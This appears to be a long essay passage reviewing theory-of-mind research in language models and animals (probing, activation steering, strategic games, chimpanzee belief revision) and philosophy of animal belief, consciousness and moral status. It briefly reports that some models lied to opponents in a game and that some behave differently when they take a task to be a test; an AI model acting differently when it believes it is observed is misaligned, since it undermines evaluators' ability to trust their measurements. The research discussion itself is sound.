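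### Matching answers and matching processes

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree about whether these models have a theory of mind partly because they mean different things by the term. Some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others whether it reaches them by the same kind of process. Most of the positive evidence concerns answers, while the altered stories are meant to test the process.

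Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot's passing would show neither that it recognised itself nor that the test is useless for animals.

A model can also give the right answer for an irrelevant reason. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom without Anne seeing, the model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen, but only because people usually keep forks there. A company may also train its model on questions the model previously got wrong, which will improve its answers to those questions without necessarily changing how it works out beliefs.

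Harder stories do not always solve the problem. A model may fail them for reasons unrelated to beliefs, such as having to keep track of more characters or understand an unfamiliar object. Writing a scene down also draws attention to details that an onlooker would ignore. For example, stating that Sam cannot smell the popcorn suggests that the smell matters.

Hu and colleagues prefer tests of whether a model uses the same process as people. That is a stricter requirement than representing mental states, because a model, like an animal, might represent them in an unfamiliar way. It could keep an internal record of what each character knows and use it to predict what the character will do, without using people's process or categories.

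Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, show that a model can identify a character's mental state but fail to use it to predict what the character will do. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, correctly answered 99.4 per cent of questions about characters' mental states, but only 28.9 per cent of questions about what the characters would do. Each question had two options, so the second score was much worse than guessing. The model may have predicted the characters' actions from facts that only the reader knew.

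Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score on behaviour to 63.2 per cent. The model could therefore use this information to some extent, but often needed prompting. Saxena and colleagues tested only three fairly small models, so their results do not show how often the strongest models make this mistake.

### Telling, asking and keeping quiet

An agent that adjusts to its partner has to choose an action, not just answer a question about a character. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a text game built around such choices, partly inspired by the chimpanzee feeding contests and the false-belief films shown to apes. The player reads about people entering and leaving a room while objects move between containers. The game then names someone who must say what is in one container, and a correct answer earns that person's team a point.

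Before the answer, the player can do nothing, or give up half a point to tell someone something or ask for information. In one scenario, a ball goes into a box and the player's teammate leaves. Someone then moves the ball to a bag and puts a banana in the box. If the teammate has to name what is in the box, the player should tell her about the banana, unless she already knows, in which case the player should save the half point. The bonobos that pointed to hidden food faced a similar choice, except that they lost no food by pointing.

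Ackerman tested 28 language models and ten people. Models older than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, did no better than chance when they had to choose without writing out any reasoning. Some newer models matched people at judging what others knew. When models could write out their reasoning, the best were nearly perfect.

To find out what made the game hard, Ackerman lengthened the scenarios by adding either irrelevant events or changes in what the characters knew. Irrelevant events had little consistent effect on models that answered directly, but more changes in knowledge made these models less accurate, even when the number of events stayed the same. This is difficult to explain if the models were only reacting to a phrase such as "leaves the room", and suggests that they were keeping some record of what each character knew.

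Many mistakes came from sharing information unnecessarily or with opponents. Without written reasoning, models tended to give information to the person who had to answer, even if she already knew it or was on the other team. A habit of being helpful could explain this, since developers reward models for giving people information. Reasoning helped the models withhold information, and some also lied to opponents.

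The same models did badly at identifying when they lacked information themselves. If the player had left the room while others stayed behind, it should have asked its teammate what was in the container. Without written reasoning, no model did this much better than chance, while people did about as well as on the other tasks. The comparison with tasks about a teammate's ignorance is not quite fair, because those scenarios described the change she had missed, whereas here the model had to infer that something might have happened that the scenario did not describe.

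Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested coordination without communication. Two copies of a model receive different professions and the same list of four words, and have to choose the same word. For a baker and a sailor, the list might be *bread*, *anchor*, *salt* and *house*. The best choice depends on what the players know about each other:

- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose *salt*, which has something to do with both.
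- If only the baker knows the other's profession, both should choose *anchor*. The sailor has no reason to think of bread, and the baker should allow for that.
- If neither knows, both should choose *house*, which has no connection with either profession.

Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word about 6 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other 13 models did so only about 20 to 30 per cent of the time when one player knew more than the other, usually because the better-informed player chose a word that its partner had no reason to choose. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini did poorly unless the prompt included an instruction to think about what its partner knew.

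The models thus did especially poorly under mutual ignorance, although the instructions stated exactly who knew what. But the expected word is not always the only sensible choice. A baker who sees *anchor* on the list might guess that its partner works at sea, and so choose *salt*. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the lists, which may have given it an advantage. Still, a single habit would not easily explain its success, because the first two conditions required different choices.

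### Recursive reasoning in two games

Researchers can also fit mathematical models to an agent's choices to see which strategy explains them best. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this with 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models in two games. In one, the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The person or language model played the employee for 150 rounds against a computer program.

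Sohail and colleagues compared several strategies. An employee using reinforcement learning repeats whatever has worked before. One using "fictitious play" estimates from past rounds how often the employer inspects, and responds to that estimate. One using "influence play" also considers how the employer will react to the employee's own choices. Influence play best explained both people's choices and GPT-5's. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did.

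GPT-4.1 did much worse at first, shirking on about 95 per cent of rounds. When it was instructed to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8 per round, about the same as people's. The best fit to its choices also changed from reinforcement learning to influence play.

The best-fitting strategy does not always show that an agent understands its opponent. Influence play also fit Gemini 2.0 Flash best when the model had to make predictions, yet those predictions were wrong more often than guesses would have been. The best-fitting strategy can also miss part of an agent's behavior. A simulation using the strategy fitted to GPT-5 switched between working and shirking less often than GPT-5 did.

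The other game was rock-paper-scissors, which the language models played with meaningless letters in place of the usual words. The computer opponents had three levels of sophistication. The simplest did not reason about the player's strategy, and each higher level added one step of the form "she will expect me to do this, so I should do that". GPT-5 outscored people against all three and did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

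GPT-5's instructions listed the previous ten rounds, which people had to remember, and it had no time limit, while people had three seconds to choose. These differences make it hard to compare how well GPT-5 and people reason about an opponent. They do not explain why GPT-5 adapted better than DeepSeek, another language model, which also received the list.

Neither game varied what the opponent could observe. In fictitious play, a "belief" about the opponent is an estimate of how often the opponent will make each choice. A cue user could form such an estimate and learn how its own choices affect the opponent's. The games therefore provide good evidence of strategic adaptation, but little evidence about whether an agent represents what another can see.

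### Reading and changing beliefs inside a model

With a language model, researchers can also examine the processing between the story and the answer. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or does not. The researchers added a statement that the pitcher contained oat milk or, in other versions, almond milk. They trained probes to detect whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

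The probes read the activity of attention heads, small components that carry information between parts of a text. Many heads showed whether the statement was true. Most carried no information about Noor's view, but a group in the middle layers let the probes classify it correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. The probes could not have done this just by detecting the words "does not see", because each version of the story appeared with both statements. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for a model that processes video.

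As with the simulated subordinate's network, a probe may read information that the model does not use to produce its answer. An outsider could work out from an office's electricity meter when the staff arrive each morning, but the staff do not consult the meter to decide when to come in.

Zhu and colleagues therefore changed the activity while the model was answering. Without any change, Mistral answered 33 per cent of false-belief questions correctly. Pushing the activity in the direction that the probe associated with Noor thinking a statement true left the score almost unchanged, at 30 per cent, even though the probe could read Noor's view from these heads. They suggest that the signal for what was really true may have been too strong.

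They then pushed the model in the direction for statements that Noor would think true but that were false. Its score on false-belief questions rose to 66 per cent, and it answered both versions of a story correctly 58 per cent of the time, up from 31. A push in a random direction had almost no effect, so the improvement did not come from merely disturbing the network.

The result was less convincing for another small model, DeepSeek-7B. The same kind of push raised its score on false-belief questions from 47 to 74 per cent but lowered its score on true-belief questions from 73 to 63 per cent. The share of cases in which it answered both versions correctly barely changed, from 37 to 38 per cent. The push may have made the model favour answers that differed from reality without improving its ability to distinguish a character's false beliefs from true ones.

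Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced more closely how models track what characters believe. In their stories, Bob might fill a bottle with beer while Carla fills a cup with coffee. They analysed three models, mainly Llama-3-70B, and found that it labels each person, container and drink internally as first or second and stores these labels together at the word for the drink. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model looks up the matching labels to identify the second drink, and only then retrieves the word "coffee".

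The researchers tested this account by copying the model's internal activity from another story into its processing of the original one. In one experiment, the correct answer was coffee in the original story and tea in the other. When they copied activity from the middle layers, the model answered *beer*, the first drink in the original story. They had apparently copied an instruction to retrieve the first drink, since copying the word "tea" should have made the model answer *tea*. When they copied activity from later layers, the model did answer *tea*.

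Prakash and colleagues then added a sentence saying whether Bob could observe Carla's actions. If he could not, the right answer to a question about what he believed her cup contained was "unknown". They copied the model's internal activity at this sentence from a story in which Bob could observe Carla into one in which he could not. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink he would have seen, so in this case its internal record of who could observe whom affected the answer.

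Animal research rarely provides such evidence. Hayashi and colleagues came closest when they silenced neurons in macaques, which removed the monkeys' bias towards the place where a mistaken person should look. But they could not replace the monkeys' record of what the person had seen with a different one and make the monkeys' prediction change to match.

A sentence in the story stated whether Bob could see, so the model did not have to work it out. The model's internal record may amount to an instruction to include Carla's drink when answering questions about Bob. Prakash and colleagues also used only two-character stories that the model already answered correctly. A useful next test would vary how Bob finds out, such as by watching through a window, hearing Carla describe the drink or reading a list. If the record from one version worked in the others, it would be more likely to represent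 access to information in general.

### Two partners and a shared log

The goggles design offers a way to test an agent without telling it what others can observe. Two invented words, *dax* and *fep*, could take the place of the coloured goggles. The experiment would have three steps:

1. The model works alone and sees one of the two words beside its own name. Under *dax*, its command to open a shared log works. Under *fep*, the same command returns a blank page. For half of the runs, the words have the opposite meanings. The model never sees another agent with either word, and nothing explains them.
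2. The experimenters check what it has learned by letting it choose a word for a task that requires the log.
3. The model meets two partners, one marked *dax* and the other *fep*. It learns that a file has moved and that the log records the new location. Either partner may have to fetch the file, and agents that can open the log read it first. The model can send one message, and learns its score only after the whole experiment.

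If the model represents its partners' access, it should send the message to the *fep* partner. If it relies on cues it has learned from other agents' behaviour, it should have no preference, because it has never seen an agent with either word. But it might also treat *fep* as a general sign of trouble and offer help wherever the word appears. Two further situations could separate these explanations:

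| Situation | Represents access | Treats *fep* as a sign of trouble | Uses cues learned from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two partners, and the log records the move | Message the *fep* partner | Message the *fep* partner | No preference |
| The log's contents also go to both partners directly | No preference | Message the *fep* partner | No preference |
| Two rivals want the file, and the model can block one | Block the *dax* rival | No reason to block the *dax* rival | No preference |

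The check in the second step matters because a model that has not learned what the words mean for itself cannot apply them to anyone else. Ackerman's results suggest that some models may fail this check. Experimenters should also run the final step with copies of the model that skipped the first step. These copies should have no preference unless the wording reveals the answer.

A model that has read about the goggles experiment may recognise its structure even when the words are new. Some models also behave differently when they interpret a task as a test, so the task should resemble their ordinary work. Sohail and colleagues found that, in the inspection game, repeated runs of one model varied much less than different people did. Twenty runs of one model are more like twenty trials with one chimpanzee than one trial with each of twenty chimpanzees, so the experiment should include several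 models.

In the models that succeed, researchers could then train a probe to detect when the log is open to the model itself, and test whether the probe also identifies which partner can read the log. They could also swap the internal activity for the two partners. If the model then messaged the other partner and blocked the other rival, the same internal record would probably be guiding both choices.

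Such a record might still concern only who can open the log. The experimenters could test this by letting the *fep* partner watch the file being moved. A model that tracks only access to the log should still send this partner the message, whereas one that represents what its partners know should send it to neither partner.

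## What tracking others' knowledge shows about the tracker's own mind

Sceptics about animal mindreading can still hold that animals have minds. Penn and Povinelli, for example, accept that an animal relying only on cues still has to perceive them, remember them and draw inferences from them.

An animal that perceives, remembers and infers might still not have beliefs. A belief is a propositional attitude, an attitude towards something that can be true or false, such as that the fruit is behind the left bag. Hoping or fearing that something is so is also a propositional attitude. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that only creatures with language have such attitudes, and that having beliefs requires being able to think about beliefs.

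### Beliefs without the concept of belief

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.

If Davidson is right that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, an ape that cannot think about beliefs has no beliefs. His view also implies that animals without language have no propositional attitudes.

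As Couto (2022) explains, Davidson reasoned that a believer has to grasp that things may not be as it takes them to be, because a belief can be false. In Davidson's example, someone who expects a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised because he realises he was wrong. Davidson also held that a creature can form the idea of a world independent of its own view only by comparing its view with someone else's, and that this comparison requires language.

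Roskies replies that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and that no single meaning makes the argument work. In a demanding sense, having the concept means being able to pass a false-belief test. Two- and three-year-olds usually fail the spoken test, but they say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they believe it. In that sense, believing would not require the concept. Some psychologists think that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If so, having the concept does not require language. The argument therefore fails even if the doubts about the infant experiments are justified.

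In a much weaker sense, a creature needs only some grasp that things may not be as it takes them to be. Roskies cites an experiment in which five-month-olds saw two toys go behind a screen, one after the other, and looked longer when the screen came down to reveal only one. Monkeys also look longer at unexpected outcomes, so this kind of surprise does not require language. Davidson could answer that the infants detected a mismatch without realising that they had been wrong, much as a thermostat detects that a room is too cold. He would then need to explain why believing something requires that realisation. As Roskies points out, a creature presumably has to be able to believe things before it can have beliefs about its beliefs.

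Roskies also considers an intermediate sense, in which a creature must attribute mental states to others, and cites competitive feeding tests as evidence that animals do this. This reply is weaker because it assumes that the animals in these tests are mindreading, which is what the logical problem puts in doubt.

Davidson had a separate worry about how to specify what an animal believes. Couto imagines a dog, Fido, whose owner is the President of the United States. When Fido wags his tail at his owner's return, he might believe that his owner is home or that the President is home. If Fido ignores the next President and greets his owner in any house, he probably has no beliefs about presidents, but many descriptions of his belief will still fit. Starzak and Newen reject the assumption that people can credit animals with beliefs only if they can specify those beliefs, and propose a notion of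 minimal belief that applies to animals. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* similarly allows that people can ascribe simple thoughts to animals, although human vocabulary fits those thoughts poorly.

Couto thinks Davidson meant only that no one could confirm that animals think, not that they don't. Describing a heat-seeking missile as believing its target is ahead may help people predict what it will do, but doesn't show that it has beliefs. For Davidson, a believer must be able to act for reasons and recognise its own errors, and training an animal is no evidence that it can do either. He wrote that "Toilet training a child or a dog is like fixing a bathtub", because the training changes behaviour without teaching the child or dog that the old behaviour was incorrect.

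### Chimpanzees that change their choices

One way to address this challenge is to see what an animal does when its evidence proves misleading. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues tested this at the Ngamba Island sanctuary, where Karg's team had also worked (*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, 2025). The chimpanzees had no rival and did not need to consider what anyone else knew.

An experimenter hid a piece of apple in one of two boxes. A chimpanzee received a clue pointing to one box and chose, then received a clue pointing to the other box and could choose again. ScienceAlert reports that seeing the food counted as strong evidence, and hearing a rattle or seeing a few crumbs as weaker evidence.

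In the first two experiments, the chimpanzees were more likely to switch when the weak clue came first than when the strong one did. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, reports a sample of 15 animals and P < 0.001 in both experiments. An animal that always followed the latest clue would have switched in both orders, and one that always kept to its first choice would never have switched. But the chimpanzees could have succeeded if each clue simply made a box more attractive, some clues more than others. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, that many other animals would probably pass this test.

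The next two experiments were harder. In the first, the experimenters added a third box with no clue and removed the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue, so they had kept track of the less promising option. The second compared repeated evidence with new evidence. According to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, shaking a box twice was less likely to change the chimpanzees' choices than dropping a second piece of food into it. This suggests they recognised the second shake as redundant, although a box with two pieces of food might also have seemed more valuable.

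In the fifth experiment, the experimenters undermined the original clue without giving a new reason to choose the other box. After a chimpanzee had chosen a box because it rattled, the experimenter revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In a visual version, the chimpanzee first saw food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple on it or a clear screen. The 22 chimpanzees switched more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (P < 0.001), and this effect did not differ significantly between the two versions (P = 0.743).

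The version with sounds is more informative than the visual one, in which a chimpanzee could switch because it no longer saw any real food. In the sound version, the rattling had stopped whether the experimenter revealed a stone or a leaf, and neither object was food. A rule such as "leave a box if something inedible comes out" would therefore have produced equal switching after either object. The chimpanzees apparently took into account what could have caused the noise.

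Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence metacognitively, that is, by thinking about their own thinking. A simpler explanation is that a chimpanzee sees the stone, infers that it made the noise and no longer expects food in the box. This requires the chimpanzee to think about the stone and the noise, but not about its own reasons. In both explanations, the chimpanzee has something very like a belief, because its expectation guides its choice and changes when the evidence for it fails. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the research, says that the animals seem to have "a rather complex awareness", but that it is unclear how they represent the evidence without language.

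Other experiments suggest that chimpanzees have some sense of when they might be wrong. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose between two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted it more often when they had not seen where the food went. They may have recognised that they were guessing, or learned that they get the food less often when they have not seen where it went.

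The 2026 abstract also describes a test in which a competitor chose the opposite box from the chimpanzee being tested. Subjects could see whether the competitor had received evidence, even when they could not see the evidence. They changed their choices more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did (P = 0.043). If this modest result holds up, it challenges Davidson's claim that comparing one's own view with another's requires language. But *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees ignored a partner that disagreed with them, although they looked again when their own view of the food conflicted with their first choice.

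### Carruthers's argument about consciousness

A chimpanzee could have beliefs without having conscious experiences. Here, an experience is conscious if there is something it is like to have it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers used to argue that this depends on a form of mindreading. His paper *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much* defends a higher-order theory, on which an experience is conscious only if it is available to a faculty that can form thoughts about it. An animal would therefore need some idea of seeing, or of how things seem. On this theory, if chimpanzees have no such idea, they have no conscious experiences, and probably no other non-human animals do either. Carruthers accepted that chimpanzees would count as conscious if they turned out to have the required thoughts.

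Carruthers based part of his case on research on vision. When someone picks up a cup, one system in the brain unconsciously guides the details of the hand movement. Another supplies the conscious experiences that the person uses to form beliefs and make plans. Both systems represent the world, but he argued that only the second produces conscious experiences because only its output is available to higher-order thought.

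Fred Dretske and Michael Tye instead defended first-order theories, on which perceptual states are conscious when they are available for forming beliefs and making decisions. If so, a subordinate who uses her view of two bananas to choose between them can have conscious experiences without having a concept of seeing, and consciousness may even extend to insects. Carruthers objected that it is unclear why being available for decisions should make a state feel like anything, but one could ask the same about being available to higher-order thought.

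A theory that denies conscious pain to chimpanzees because they cannot think about their own experiences would also deny it to human newborns, who presumably cannot do so either. Many people would rather reject the theory than accept that conclusion. Its defenders could say that the required thoughts are simple enough for babies, but then those thoughts may be simple enough for many animals too.

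Seacord (2011) argues in *Animals, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Higher-Order Theories of Mind* that some animals are conscious even if the higher-order theory is correct. She cites evidence that they can read other animals' minds and monitor their own. The evidence of self-monitoring is more directly relevant, because the theory requires animals to represent their own experiences rather than those of others. An animal might have one ability without the other, so failing a mindreading test would suggest a lack of consciousness only if both abilities depend on the same faculty.

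Carruthers thought that animals' minds could be much like ours even if animals are not conscious. A person and a monkey may both choose a red fruit because they see that it is red, believe that red fruit is ripe and want ripe fruit. The person's experience is conscious, but Carruthers argued that this does not explain the choice. He was willing to credit even insects with perceptions and beliefs.

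By 2019, when he published the book *Human and Animal Minds*, Carruthers had moved from higher-order theory to global workspace theory, a change described in *For animal consciousness, is there a fact of the matter?* (2020). Villena's review, also titled *Human and Animal Minds*, explains that on this theory the brain makes a state conscious by broadcasting it to systems for planning, remembering, reporting and other tasks. Animal brains resemble this arrangement to varying degrees. But Carruthers thinks that people's concept of conscious experience comes from their own case and is all-or-nothing, so it doesn't settle whether a partly similar mind is conscious.

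He therefore concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious. In *5. The Positive Semantic Argument*, he says the same of human infants. In *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, he argues that someone who knew exactly how a monkey's mind worked, and how it was like and unlike a human's, would have nothing more to discover about it.

*Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness* (2020) argues that Carruthers applies a double standard. He treats the ordinary assumption that consciousness has no degrees as beyond challenge, but gives up the equally ordinary assumption that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious. Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, argues that Carruthers's reasoning would also imply that there are no facts about human consciousness. Whether or not these objections succeed, Carruthers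 no longer holds that an animal's consciousness depends on its ability to read minds.

### What follows for moral status

A creature has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. Many philosophers base moral status on sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure. On this view, a hen that can suffer has moral status even if it knows nothing about other minds, and tracking what others know does not give moral status to a machine that feels nothing. Mindreading would matter only if sentience depended on it, as Carruthers's earlier theory implies.

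Carruthers did not think his earlier theory justified indifference to animals. He suggested that people find it hard to sympathise with unconscious pain because they cannot imagine it, and that animal suffering might matter equally on either kind of theory. Simon, in another review titled *Human and Animal Minds*, reports that Carruthers later held that consciousness is not what matters morally. *Animal Belief* (2000) similarly argues that animals have no beliefs but that this has no moral implications. These are minority positions. The stakes are high because denying that animals are conscious can serve as an excuse for how people treat them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* points out.

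Other views base moral status on social or rational capacities, such as the ability to act for reasons. On these views, evidence of mindreading bears directly on an animal's moral status, and so does evidence that chimpanzees revise their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguments that base animals' moral status on their social abilities date back to ancient philosophy. Roskies mentions the Great Ape Project, a modern campaign for great apes to have legal rights as persons. But human newborns have few social or rational capacities, so these views need another reason to give newborns full moral status. If that reason is that newborns can suffer, it applies to many animals too.

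### Behavioural markers and artificial systems

Researchers looking for sentience in animals often rely on behavioural markers, such as tending a wound. Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews, in *What Has Feelings?* (2023), point out that such evidence is much less useful for a language model. Unlike a crab that protects an injured claw, the model has learned from enormous amounts of human writing, including descriptions of feelings and how people respond to them, so it can reproduce the markers without having the feelings.

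For the same reason, high scores on false-belief stories are weak evidence that a model has beliefs or feelings of its own. Agents trained from scratch in gridworlds have not learned from such text, but researchers may have rewarded them for the behaviour being tested.

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, propose looking at how a system works instead. They assume, controversially, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, and they derive 14 indicators from scientific theories. One, from global workspace theory, is a bottleneck that limits which information the system can share among its parts. Another, from higher-order theories, is a mechanism that monitors the system's own perceptions and distinguishes reliable ones from noise. The more indicators a system has, the stronger the case for taking its possible consciousness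 seriously. They thought none of the systems they examined was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators.

The ability to track what others know is not one of the 14 indicators. The fixed-rule program that solved every Standoff trial kept a perfect record of what its rival had seen, but it had no workspace and did not monitor its own perceptions. Another system could have both features and be unable to track a rival at all. However, the indicators are only as reliable as the theories behind them, which disagree about what consciousness requires.
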